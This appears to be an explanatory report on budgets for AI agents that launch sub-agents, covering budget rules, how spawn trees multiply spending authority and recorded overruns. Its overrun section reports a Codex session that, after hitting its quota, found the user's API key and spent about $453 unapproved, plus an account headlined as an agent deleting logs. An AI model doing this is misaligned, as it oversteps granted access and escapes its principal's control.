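# Budgets for AI agents that launch sub-agents: inherited, divided or granted anew

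## Sub-agents, budgets and who grants them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its task and everything that has happened so far, chooses an action such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes. Some agents can launch other agents. An agent that splits a task and hands out the parts is a *planner* (many developers say "orchestrator"). The agents it launches are its *sub-agents*, and the planner is their parent. Sub-agents can sometimes launch agents of their own, and the whole group then forms a *spawn tree* with the first agent at the root. The person or organisation they all act for is the *principal*.

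Running agents costs money, and some agents can also buy things or change other people's systems, so principals give them budgets. A single agent's budget works much like a company card with a limit, but budgeting for a tree of agents is harder. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts with a procurement agent that a user authorises to spend at most $500. The agent can create workers, and the workers can create specialists. Suppose it launches three workers to buy from three suppliers. Each worker might hold $500 of its own, a share of the original $500, or only the right to draw on it. If each holds $500 of its own, somebody must have had the right to grant it. The principal approved $500 for the whole task, and in many systems nobody has decided whether that approval also lets the procurement agent grant further sums.

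### How a planner works

*Planning* here is one of several ordinary actions the agent can take. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that creates sub-agents as it needs them. At each step, its planner can act directly, delegate part of the task, or finish. To delegate, it specifies the sub-agent's instruction, context, permitted tools and model. The result comes back like any other tool result, and the planner can then launch more sub-agents based on what the earlier ones found.

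According to Anthropic's documentation, a sub-agent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally starts with an empty context window, the text a model can take in at one time. It does not see the earlier conversation or the files already read by the planner that launched it. The planner sends it a summary of the job, and the sub-agent works in its own window and returns a summary. By default, sub-agents can be nested three layers deep below the main conversation, and 20 can run at once. Claude Code does not limit the total number launched in a session.

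Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an automated code review in which the planner receives a proposed change to a program and sends out four sub-agents to check it for security holes, test coverage, style, and fit with the rest of the architecture. The planner then merges their findings into one review. The weak point is the planner, because if the security sub-agent finds a flaw that is relevant to the architecture, the planner has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Details tend to get lost after several such hand-offs.

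*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, lists OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor among the products that support the same pattern. These products differ in who decides to launch sub-agents. According to an older version of OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation, Codex would launch them only on an explicit request. In newer documentation, OpenAI describes an "Ultra" setting at which the model may delegate suitable work on its own initiative. A principal who sets a budget at the start may therefore not know how many agents will draw on it.

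### Why developers split tasks, and what it costs

One reason to launch sub-agents is to limit how much each agent reads. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, points out that most of an agent's bill is for reading, because every step sends the model the instructions, the tool definitions and the conversation so far again. He cites telemetry from the company Vantage in which input tokens make up about 85% of the cost of a typical session.

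Splitting a task can reduce how much history an agent re-reads. If a task has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the first step has no history to read, the last has 19,000 tokens, and the total is 190,000. Two runs of ten steps would re-read 45,000 tokens each, or 90,000 together. If the second run also needs a 1,000-token summary of the first and reads it at every step, that adds 10,000, and the total is still only a little over half the original. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves more generally that cutting a task where a single link joins two parts never raises the total cost of context. The proof assumes advance knowledge of the task's course, which a planner seldom has, and leaves out the techniques agents use to compress their own history. Providers also charge less for text that a model has recently read, which reduces the saving.

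Short context windows can improve the work as well as make it cheaper, but the benefit depends on how much the context limit would constrain a single agent. *OrchBench* (2026), which tests delegation plans in a simulator, varied that limit. At 16,000 tokens, several agents beat one by 0.302 on the benchmark's quality score. At 128,000 tokens, the average advantage shrank to 0.007, and the single agent did better in 82% of the pairings of model and problem. The average stayed above zero because of the largest problems, which had 100 subtasks and still forced the single agent to compress its history 240 times on average.

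The other reason is speed, since sub-agents can work in parallel. In June 2025 Anthropic published an account of its research system, which the developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the system divided the lookups among sub-agents and found the answers, while a single agent searching sequentially failed. On the company's internal research test, the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. These results come from models of spring 2025, and looking up hundreds of unrelated facts is among the easiest tasks to divide. Parallel work is harder when the parts are connected. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes workers that each spend time rediscovering the same background and then produce outputs that somebody has to reconcile, which can take longer overall than doing the parts in order.

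Splitting work among sub-agents uses more tokens, often many more. Anthropic's 2025 account put single agents at about 4 times the tokens of a chat and multi-agent systems at about 15 times. Because it compares research projects with chats, the second figure reflects both splitting the work and doing more of it. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) summarises a fairer comparison from Anthropic's January 2026 guidance, in which multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go to copying context to several agents, sending messages between them, and summarising results for the next hand-off. Anthropic says that "agent teams" in Claude Code, which are several full copies of the program working together, use about 7 times the tokens of a standard session when the teammates plan before they act, and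 that usage grows roughly in proportion to team size.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found a smaller premium when it compared a single agent with a pair made up of a planner that decided and an executor that acted. In one comparison, the pair cost 43% more per task, $0.80 against $0.56. The pair brought a modest gain in success with weaker models, but the single agent stayed competitive and was consistently cheaper. UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents* describe a much larger Anthropic experiment, in which 16 agents wrote a compiler over two weeks. They ran about 2,000 sessions, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, and cost just under $20,000. For a while all 16 were stuck on the same bug, and the extra agents didn't help until the experimenters changed how the work was divided.

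Premiums run from under one half to tenfold, so sub-agents may do better merely because they spend more. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested this by letting a single agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as the average group of agents. The extra spending improved its results on most of the tasks but did not account for all of the group's advantage. The test covered one small model and four tasks, so it settles little, but it does show that a group should be compared with a single agent that has the budget of the whole tree.

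### What a budget can limit

An agent's budget can limit other resources besides money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) treats a budget as a list of separate limits, any one of which stops the agent when it is exhausted. According to its *Budget* documentation, the agent program from the software company Docker can limit money, tokens and working time, in any combination. These limits and the examples in Zhu and Wang cover most of what a designer would want to count.

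| What the budget limits | Example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 tokens | Ye and Tan |
| Model charges | $0.50 for a run | Docker |
| Turns of the agent's loop | 10 rounds | Ye and Tan |
| Time | 10 minutes of work | Docker |
| Tool calls | 100 paid calls to outside services | Zhu and Wang |
| Purchases | $500 | Zhu and Wang |
| Actions that may be irreversible | 20 writes to a live system | Zhu and Wang |

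None of these seven measures can reliably replace another. An agent can place a $500 order with a few hundred tokens, so a tight token budget doesn't prevent a bad purchase. A dollar budget can also miss token use, because Docker's program cannot price a privately hosted model until the developer enters a price, and until then the model's work adds nothing to the count of money spent. Time can be counted as elapsed time or as total working time. Ten sub-agents that work in parallel for ten minutes use ten minutes of elapsed time and a hundred minutes of working time. Docker counts working time, partly so that a budget does not run out while the user is away.

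All of these allowances get used up, unlike permissions. An agent allowed 100 paid calls has none left after the hundredth, but permission to read a folder doesn't run out however often the agent reads it. Developers often set both in the same place, which makes them easy to confuse. For example, the sub-agent settings in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* include `tools`, which lists what the sub-agent may use, and `maxTurns`, which limits how many turns it may take. Ye and Tan separate the two in their formal definition, under which an agent hired for data analysis has no right to call a payment service, however much of its budget remains.

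The difference between permissions and budgets matters as soon as there are two sub-agents. A planner can give both the same permission without using it up, but only one of them can make the last paid call. Zhu and Wang write that two sub-agents may hold the same narrow scope "while only one may consume the remaining unit."

### Ceilings and balances

A limit of $500 can be a *ceiling*, a number against which the software checks one agent's spending, or a *balance*, which falls with every dollar spent. For an agent working alone, the two have the same effect, provided that the software adds up all its purchases. They differ when two workers each place an order for $400. If each has a ceiling of $500, both orders pass. If they draw on one balance of $500, the first order leaves $100 and the second fails.

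Product documentation does not always use these terms this way. Docker calls its limit a ceiling, but it is a balance when several agents refer to the same named budget, because they all draw it down together and the spending accumulates over the whole session. Zhu and Wang describe AIP, a scheme for checking the identity and permissions of agents, in which each signed credential carries a maximum in dollars. This maximum can only stay the same or shrink as one agent passes authority to the next, but it is still a ceiling, and AIP leaves the software that runs the agents to add up what all the holders have spent.

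That sum has to include the sub-agents' usage. In the toolkit that developers use to build on Claude Code, one field reports token usage and another reports usage by model. Anthropic warns that the first undercounts when there are sub-agents, and directs developers to the second for the whole tree. A program that subtracted the first from a balance would overstate how much of the budget was left.

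### Five rules for passing a budget down

When a planner launches a sub-agent, the software that runs them can treat the budget in one of five ways.

- A *new grant* gives the sub-agent an allowance without taking anything from its parent's.
- A *copied ceiling* holds the sub-agent to a limit no higher than its parent's, without counting what its siblings hold.
- A *divided budget* subtracts the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's at the moment the parent gives it.
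- A *shared pool* is one balance from which the parent and all its sub-agents draw.
- *Nested caps* put a limit on each sub-agent on top of a shared pool, and count every charge against all the agents above it as well.

Whose $500 the procurement workers spend depends on the budget rule. With a divided budget, a shared pool or nested caps, they spend the sum that the principal approved. With a new grant, they spend other money, which someone has to approve. A copied ceiling limits how much each worker may spend but doesn't specify whose money it is.

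In Zhu and Wang's design, only an *issuer* can create a budget, which it does once, after verifying the principal's approval. Other trusted software can split that budget and reallocate the parts, but the agents themselves can only propose work. A planner with $500 that wanted to give $500 to each of three workers would have to ask the issuer for another $1,000. Much everyday software has no such step. In Claude Code, for example, the `maxTurns` setting is part of a sub-agent's definition, and each launch creates a new instance with its own turns. In effect, whoever wrote the definition grants the budget, perhaps months before the task existed, and the planner decides how many times it is granted.

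## How splitting a task multiplies spending authority

If a planner can give the same allowance to any number of sub-agents, the system can spend more than the amount in its settings. The principal needs to know the *effective authority* of the spawn tree, which is the most that all its agents together can spend or do before some limit stops them. In the simplest case, described in Docker's documentation, a run could spend N times its maximum cost by launching N sub-agents if every agent had its own allowance. The total grows much faster once sub-agents can launch agents of their own.

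### The growth formula

Suppose every agent, including the first, gets a new grant of b dollars. Each agent can launch k sub-agents, and launching may go d levels below the root. The first level then has k agents. The second has k², because each of those k agents launches k more, and level d has kᵈ. Adding the levels gives

effective authority = b × (1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ)

With b = $5 and k = 5, the total grows like this:

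| Levels below the root | Agents at the lowest level | Agents in the whole tree | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | $30 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 | $155 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 | $780 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 | $3,905 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 | $19,530 |

The $5 is only an example, but the last row uses real settings. OpenClaw, an agent program, by default allows five levels of sub-agents and five active children per agent, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. In a full tree, 80% of the agents are at the lowest level, so most of the spending authority belongs to agents whose instructions have passed through five others.

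Giving sub-agents smaller budgets than their parents slows this growth but doesn't necessarily stop it. If each of five children gets half its parent's allowance, every level still holds two and a half times as much as the one above, and the root and five levels below it hold about $810 in total. If each child gets a fifth, every level holds $5, and the same six levels hold $30. The total stays at $5 only with a divided budget.

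A rule that compares each sub-agent only with its parent can miss this multiplication of spending authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, has one rule that each child's budget must fit within what its parent has left, and another that the combined budgets of concurrent children must fit within that amount. In Zhu and Wang's procurement example, three workers with $500 each would satisfy the first rule and break the second. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that no agent in a chain of delegation can reach more than the agent above it, which helps contain the damage if an attacker takes over one sub-agent. But a chain is a single path through the tree of agents, so the theorem does not limit what siblings can do together.

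### What each limit does to the total

Limiting depth removes whole levels from the total, starting with the largest. In the five-level example, removing one level cuts the total from $19,530 to $3,905. Keeping all five levels but reducing the children per agent from five to four cuts it to $6,825. OpenAI warns that raising Codex's depth limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of launches, and that its cap on open agents doesn't remove the cost risk.

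A shallow tree can also be expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of sub-agents in parallel in one session. If each agent has a $5 budget, a planner and 200 sub-agents directly below it could spend $1,005.

The k in the formula is the number of sub-agents that an agent can launch over its whole life. Many programs cap only the number active at once, which doesn't limit the total if the planner can replace those that finish. Suppose each planner in the table's two-level tree runs four sets of five children, one set after another. The root launches 20 sub-agents and each of those launches 20 more, making 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 agents. Together they can spend $2,105 instead of $155. No more than 31 agents run at the same time, so the cap never blocks a launch.

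Claude Code lets new sub-agents replace finished ones. By default, at most 20 can run at once, and a launch that fails at that limit works again once the number falls. Suppose a developer gave each sub-agent $5, and each took ten minutes to spend it. With 20 always running, the system would go through 120 sub-agents and $600 an hour, or 960 sub-agents and $4,800 in eight hours. A concurrency cap limits how fast the system can spend, which gives somebody time to intervene, but the total still depends on how long the run lasts.

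Resuming an old sub-agent can have the same effect as launching a new one. Anthropic explains that when a sub-agent in Claude Code stops at its turn limit, the planner can resume it. If each resumed run starts with a full count of turns, a sub-agent limited to 20 turns can take 220 after ten resumptions. Resuming a finished sub-agent also skips the check on how many are running, so more than 20 sub-agents can run at once.

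A cap on total launches does limit total spending, whatever the tree's shape. If a run can launch at most N sub-agents, it has at most N + 1 agents and can spend at most b × (N + 1). Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes such a cap for scripts that Claude writes to launch sub-agents. A run can have up to 16 agents working at once by default, and up to 1,000 in total. At $5 each, 1,000 agents could spend $5,000.

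Restarts and repeated runs can raise that figure. When an agent's output stops arriving, the agent restarts from the same prompt, up to five times. If every attempt came with a new $5, the 1,000 agents could spend $30,000. The cap also covers only one run, and with the "ultracode" setting on, a single request can lead to several runs in a row. Claude Code shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents, but doesn't pause the run.

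If nobody has capped launches, the planner's own grant still limits them, because each launch uses some of the planner's tokens. But this limit is loose. If a parent spends five cents per launch on writing the instructions and reading the result, a $5 grant pays for 100 launches. If every sub-agent also receives $5, two levels of launches could produce 10,101 agents, including the planner, with grants totaling $50,505.

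### Purchases that stay below an approval threshold

Splitting a task can also bypass a rule that requires human approval. Suppose a company requires approval for purchases above $100, and a planner has to equip five new employees. It launches one sub-agent per employee, and each buys a $96 chair. The company spends $480 without anyone's approval. A single agent might have ordered all five chairs together, and that order would have needed approval.

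Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent with the same $100 threshold and a daily limit of $250. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is below the threshold, but together they come to $270 and break the daily limit. Software that checks one purchase at a time can't detect this, however accurate it is, because no single purchase contains the total. Financial regulators know the pattern from *structuring*, in which somebody deliberately splits a large transaction into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. In the cases that Kurady and colleagues study, though, every component does its job correctly.

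Their remedy is to check the running total as well as each purchase. The software must then identify which purchases belong together, and Kurady and colleagues note that aliases and multiple accounts can prevent this. Sub-agents can easily cause the same problem. If each of the five chair buyers has its own account, and the $250 daily limit applies to each account separately, every purchase passes both checks and the group could spend $1,250 a day.

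An approval threshold and a budget therefore can't replace each other. A $500 budget would block the purchase of the sixth chair, but it would let an agent spend $480 on a single item without approval. Muruaga uses both, with approval for individual high-impact actions and budgets for what accumulates. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, likewise checks each payment against a maximum and then against cumulative limits.

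Cumulative limits also have gaps when they apply to a single session. Muruaga tested his design against 24 attack variants, and the only one that succeeded was spread across several sessions, each of which started with an empty history. Spending totals can have the same gap. Docker's budgets, for example, reset with each new session.

### Why ordinary delegation is enough

A planner can multiply its budget without any bad intent, because the natural way to split a task often creates one sub-agent for each item. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each sub-agent works on one entry from a larger collection. It has the same tools as its parent and can also launch sub-agents, so it can split a complex entry again. OpenAI describes an experimental Codex tool that launches one worker for each spreadsheet row. If a principal tested such a system on ten rows and then gave it a thousand, the system's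 effective spending authority would grow by a factor of about a hundred, even though no setting had changed.

Sub-agents can also overspend by trying to do good work. In *Multi-agent crews and runaway spend*, a developer on the forum for CrewAI, an agent framework, describes a research sub-agent that decides it needs three paid calls to an outside service. If the first results aren't satisfactory, nothing stops it from making three more. The developer worries about a crew of five such agents, none of which can see what the others are spending. If all five repeated their research once, each would make six paid calls, and the crew would make 30.

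### Rate limits and tool quotas

A rate limit restricts how many requests an agent can send in a given time. If each sub-agent gets its own limit, the total number of requests allowed grows with every sub-agent launched. SatGate, which sells spending controls for agents, gives the example of a planner limited to 100 requests a minute whose sub-agents each get another 100. Eight agents could then send 800 requests a minute. Claude Code avoids this for its subscription limits by counting sub-agents' requests towards the same account as the main conversation.

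Even a shared rate limit doesn't cap total spending, since it resets every minute. A limit of 100 requests a minute still allows 48,000 in eight hours, and the cost depends on what each request does.

Tool quotas don't refill, so the growth formula applies to them directly. If each agent in the two-level tree can make 20 writes to a live system, the 31 agents can make 620 in total. Extra writes can matter more than the same growth in spending, because a company may be able to return surplus chairs but not recover overwritten records.

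Not every sub-agent needs authority to act. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes the tree of agents that explore in a closed environment from the smaller tree of agents that are allowed to take irreversible actions. If only two of the 31 agents can write to the live system, the quota adds up to 40 writes, however many others are reading and drafting.

### Worst cases and typical runs

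Real trees rarely get close to these totals. To reach $19,530, every agent above the lowest level would have to launch five others, and all 3,906 agents would have to spend their full budgets. *AgentSpawn* (2026), which describes a coding system that launches sub-agents when it needs them, reports that this raised average use from 87,000 to 134,000 tokens per task, a 54% increase that is far below the multiples in the table. Wang points out that strict limits on launches, which guard against the worst case, can also prevent useful exploration.

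But a few runs can cost far more than the average. Wang calculates the expected size of a tree in which each agent with authority passes it on to R others on average. If R is below one, the expected number of such agents is 1 / (1 − R), so R = 0.8 gives an average of five. If the number that each agent launches follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, about one tree in 40 has more than 30 agents. With $5 each, the agents in an average tree could spend $25 in total, and those in one tree in 40 could spend over $150. A principal who starts a hundred runs a week should expect two or three of that size.

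The independence assumption probably makes these figures too optimistic. Agents in the same tree often share a model, a set of instructions and an outside service, so whatever makes one repeat its work may affect the rest. Wang makes the related point that if all the agents share a defect, making each one more reliable in other ways does not remove the risk of harm.

A spending limit exists mainly for runs that go wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed budget overruns, some of which involved delegation. The limit also has to take effect during the run. Microsoft warns that a monthly cap on an account or team may trip only after the run that overspent has finished. Such a cap might prevent the next expensive run, but it can't replace a limit on the current one.

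### Calculating effective authority from a system's settings

A designer can work out the total from a few settings. For example, a system might give each agent a new $5 grant, allow two levels of sub-agents and five active children per agent, and cap launches at 200 per run. Each agent can restart once with a new grant, and restarts don't count as launches.

1. **Find the allowance for one resource.** Start with money, then repeat the calculation for tokens, paid calls and irreversible actions. With a divided budget, a shared pool or nested caps, the total for a run is the root budget, and the designer can go straight to step 6. If an agent holds several spending policies, count everything they allow together, because under some systems, including *AESP*, a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. In the example, the allowance is $5.

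2. **Add restarts and resumptions.** Multiply the allowance by the number of times that one agent can receive it. With one restart, $5 becomes $10.

3. **Count the children an agent can launch over its whole life.** If the settings cap only active children, multiply that cap by the number of sets that could run one after another. Use the shortest time in which a sub-agent could spend its allowance, since a timeout fixes only the longest, and a purchase may take seconds. The example has no limit on replacement, so five active children could become any number.

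4. **Apply the depth limit.** Count the root as level zero and put the numbers into the growth formula. Without replacement, two levels would give 31 agents and $310. With unlimited replacement, the formula gives no upper bound.

5. **Apply any cap on total launches.** Add one for the root, and use this number of agents if it is smaller than the result of step 4. Here the cap allows 201 agents, which can spend $2,010.

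6. **Multiply by the number of runs.** Check whether the cap applies to a run, a session or a day, and whether an agent or a schedule can start another run without asking anyone. Three runs a day would bring the example to $6,030.

7. **Look for a limit above the whole tree.** A prepaid balance can replace the calculated total if it is lower and the software checks it before every charge. If the software checks only between turns, as Docker's does, add the most that the turns already in progress could cost.

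8. **Compare the result with what the principal approved.** If the principal meant to allow $500 a day, the example's settings allow about twelve times as much. The designer can lower the total by changing the settings, or ask the principal to approve the larger sum.

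## Recorded overruns in systems that launch sub-agents

Public records confirm that agent systems overspend, sometimes because of sub-agents, but they can't show how often this happens. The main record, Khan's catalogue of June 2026, has 110 entries from GitHub, where many developers share code and discuss faults. Khan counts 63 entries as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun with reproducible symptoms. In another 28, project maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such a control and five borderline cases.

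### How Khan chose and coded the cases

Khan selected 21 agent projects that had at least 1,000 GitHub stars in January 2026 and either offered a budget setting or had a public issue whose title mentioned overspending. He then searched their issues for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each issue he kept had to contain a reported loss, a description of the fault, or an acknowledgement from a maintainer.

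Khan searched for failures, so his catalogue can't show what share of runs go over budget. That would require a count of the runs that went well, and people don't file issues about those. The catalogue also omits closed products such as Cursor. The number of entries rose from 18 for 2023 to 52 for 2025, but Khan doesn't treat the rise as evidence that overruns became more common, because far more people were using agents by then.

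The catalogue shows that similar faults recur in projects built by different people. To check whether his search terms had produced this result, Khan chose 20 popular agent projects without first checking them for budget problems, and found qualifying issues in 12. This check is weaker than the main catalogue, because one person classified all the issues and judged most of the qualifying ones from the title and first comment.

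For the main catalogue, a second rater labelled each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request, without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89%. Khan also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure of 63 confirmed incidents comes from a separate grouping that Khan made afterwards, so the kappa supports it only indirectly.

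### Eight kinds of overrun

Khan also sorted all 110 entries by what had driven up the cost.

| Mechanism | What happens | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | The system keeps repeating a step that fails | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost reporting | Usage figures are missing or wrong | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | The agent re-reads an ever longer history | 13 | 7 |
| Storage | Stored data multiply the cost | 13 | 5 |
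| No working budget control | The framework has no overall limit, or a broken one | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation | Several sub-agents spend at the same time | 11 | 6 |
| Ignored settings | The framework drops an option meant for the model provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | One file takes up far more tokens than expected | 6 | 2 |

These counts are approximate. When the second rater sorted the entries by mechanism, kappa was only 0.44, and the two raters agreed reliably only on poor cost reporting and media costs. Many incidents have several causes. When a framework ignores a retry limit, for example, the incident involves both a retry loop and an ignored setting.

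Most of the losses users reported were modest. The largest, about $2,150, accounts for much of the catalogue's total. A Claude Code user lost $235 in four days while the program repeatedly compressed its own history. Khan argues that a working spending cap would limit the damage from all eight mechanisms. He found no case in which a limit had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but this is weak evidence about how well limits work, because people rarely report overruns that a limit prevented.

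### The delegation entries

The 11 delegation entries share a pattern that Khan calls a race. Suppose a planner has $5 left and launches three sub-agents that each need $3. All three check the balance, see $5 and go ahead, and the software subtracts the $9 only afterwards. The overrun happens even though the whole tree has a limit, because the software doesn't reserve money when it checks the balance. In the issue threads, maintainers typically recommend a lock, which makes the other sub-agents wait while one checks the balance and reserves what it needs.

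A per-agent limit would also have worked if the three limits had totaled $5 or less. A monthly account limit would not have prevented the problem unless the account was nearly empty.

These entries are therefore poor evidence about new grants. In the pattern Khan describes, sub-agents share one budget and overdraw it, whereas new grants let them overspend even when the software checks every purchase correctly. The count of 11 is also uncertain, because retry loops are hard to distinguish from delegation. The count covers the whole catalogue, which includes requests and acknowledged gaps, so there may be fewer than 11 confirmed delegation incidents.

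Limits can also be too tight. In another entry, a multi-agent example from the documentation of Pydantic AI, an agent framework, stopped because it reached its own default token limit.

### Codex users who ran out of quota

More detailed reports come from users of OpenAI's Codex. Many of them pay for a subscription, which comes with five-hour and weekly quotas (Woolf, 2026, *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents*). Woolf values a full weekly quota on a $100-a-month plan at $25. A user who exhausts it loses access until the next reset but isn't automatically charged more.

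Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes Codex issue 30246, a bug report from June 2026. The user reported that parallel agents doing simple reviews had used up a weekly quota in hours, at an estimated 20 to 50 times the normal rate. The report concerns quota rather than money billed. It mentions 632 concurrent entries for agent loops within one second, but only 248 sessions over two days, so the entries probably don't represent 632 separate agents.

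Vaughan blames a setting that lets Codex delegate without being asked, and recommends combining it with a token limit that all agents in a session share. Such a limit would have stopped the run if the 248 sessions all belonged to one tree. If the user or a script had started them separately, each would have had its own limit, and only an account-wide limit, such as the weekly quota, would have covered them all. The quota did stop the run, but only after the user had lost the rest of the week's allowance.

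Faults at OpenAI may have caused part of the drain. In late June, users found that a single message could empty their whole quota. On its status page, OpenAI attributed some of the complaints to fraud-prevention software that had wrongly restricted accounts, and called the impact limited. On June 30 the company reported further faults, according to *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Codex had run automatic code reviews too often, created extra sub-tasks because of a fault in how it split tasks, retried work in the background and miscounted usage. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and reset users' quotas twice within 48 hours.

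A limit on each agent tree could have stopped the extra sub-tasks. It might have missed the automatic reviews, because no planner had launched them, so a user would also have needed an account limit. Neither limit is reliable if the usage count is wrong.

### Why counting agents isn't enough

A cap on launches would have made little difference in a case described in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A user left Codex running overnight in an old session with a long history and woke to find 4% of the quota left. His wife had run the same setup in a new session. His run launched 360 sub-agents and hers 352, but his used 2.6 times as much.

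The user's explanation is that each sub-agent first received a copy of its parent's entire history. If that history was 200,000 tokens long, the 360 copies would contain 72 million tokens before any sub-agent did any work. This is one comparison between two machines, and the tasks may have differed in other ways. Still, the number of agents was almost the same, so a launch cap that allowed her run would have allowed nearly all of his. A token limit on the whole tree would have stopped his run earlier if it counted the copied text.

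Token limits don't account for price differences between models. In *Issue where ChatGPT Codex sub-agents inherit the parent model*, another forum user reports that several sub-agents assigned a model called Luna ran on the parent's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, instead, and that the quota ran out almost at once. If Sol costs more per token, a token limit would not have reflected the extra cost of the switch. A limit set in money, or one that weighted tokens differently for each model, could have done so.

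A few agents can also use a lot of tokens if they run for long enough. Rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* describes a single prompt from November 2026 that kept Claude Code working for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived sub-agents used 2.34 billion of those tokens, an average of about 106 million each. A launch cap low enough to prevent this would have ruled out most ordinary parallel work. A lifetime limit of 20 million tokens per sub-agent would have held the 22 to a total of 440 million, but only if the count didn't reset whenever the planner sent a sub-agent a new message.

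Such messages can account for most of a system's token use. In *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*, SoluTerminal (2026) traced one week of its Claude use, measured in weighted tokens rather than dollars. Turns started by messages from other agents accounted for 57% of that use, and turns started by people for about 20%. The median turn started by an agent's message had a context of about 500,000 tokens, so even a short question could use many tokens. SoluTerminal doesn't describe this as an overrun, but a system that charges a parent's budget only when it launches a sub-agent would miss most of this use.

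### Estimated losses and actual bills

The largest reported loss is also the least well supported. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, Cross (2026) writes that one Codex prompt led to 826 child tasks on July 10, 2026. The $78,000 is an estimate of the token cost, not a billed amount, and the OpenAI statements that Cross reports concern other incidents. The figure is therefore a poor basis for setting a safety margin. If the account is accurate, the obvious missing control was a limit on the whole tree of tasks, since they all came from one prompt.

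In a smaller case from the same month, OpenAI did bill the user. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* describes a Codex session that ran out of quota and then wrote a program to continue the work through OpenAI's paid developer API. The program found the user's access key in a local settings file. It spent about $453 in one day, and the user's July bill came to $812 despite the account's $600 limit. The user concluded that the limit had worked only as a notification.

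Codex had launched an ordinary program rather than a sub-agent, but the effect was the same as a new grant. The subscription had run out, and the key gave the work access to more money without anyone's approval. A limit inside Codex would not have helped, because its log contained none of the paid requests, which the user found on the billing page.

A $600 limit that blocked requests would have cut the July bill by $212 but would still have allowed much of the overrun. The rest of the month's usage came to about $359, so the program could have spent at least $241 before reaching the limit. To stop the program sooner, the user would have needed to set a lower limit on that key or keep the key where the agent couldn't read it.

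## Choosing between new, copied, divided and shared budgets

Suppose a principal approves $100 for a market study. The planner spends $10 working out how to split it, then launches four sub-agents at once. Three turn out to need $10, $10 and $15. The fourth has to buy data and needs $45. If the planner spends nothing more, the study costs $90, so the $100 is enough. But nobody knows the four costs in advance, and the outcome depends on how the planner's budget passes to the sub-agents.

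| Rule | What each sub-agent gets | Most the tree can spend | Result if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grant | $100 | $500 | All four finish |
| Copied ceiling | A limit of $90 | $370 | All four finish |
| Divided budget, equal shares | $22.50 | $100 | The fourth stops until the others return $32.50 |
| Shared pool | Access to the remaining $90 | $100 | All four finish, with $10 left |
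| Nested caps | Access to the same $90, up to $50 each | $100 | All four finish, with $10 left |

The $500 includes the planner's $100. The $370 is the $10 already spent plus four ceilings of $90. It would be $460 if the planner could still spend its remaining $90.

When all goes well, the study costs $90 under four of the five rules, and also under the fifth if the other sub-agents return the money they don't spend. The rules differ more when something fails. Suppose the second sub-agent, which has a $10 job, gets stuck in a loop and keeps spending until a limit stops it. The four sub-agents work in parallel and spend at the same rate. Under the divided budget, unused shares go to the fourth sub-agent.

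| Rule | The looping sub-agent spends | The fourth gets, of the $45 it needs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grant of $100 | $100 | $45 | $180 |
| Copied ceiling of $90 | $90 | $45 | $170 |
| Equal shares of $22.50, with returns | $22.50 | $42.50 | $100 |
| Shared pool of $90 | $32.50 | $32.50 | $100 |
| Nested caps of $50 | $32.50 | $32.50 | $100 |
| Nested caps of $15, $15, $20 and $50 | $15 | $45 | $95 |

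With new grants or copied ceilings, the fourth sub-agent has the money it needs, but total spending goes far over the approved $100. The other rules keep the total within $100, but the loop uses money that the fourth sub-agent needs, except in the last row, where the caps fit the jobs.

### The case for new grants

New grants make the most sense when the planner cannot predict what a job will cost. A sub-agent that has to find out why a program crashes might need $2 or $80. If the planner gives it a $20 share, it may spend most of that money and stop without finding the cause. New grants also prevent a sub-agent that wastes its money from reducing the others' budgets.

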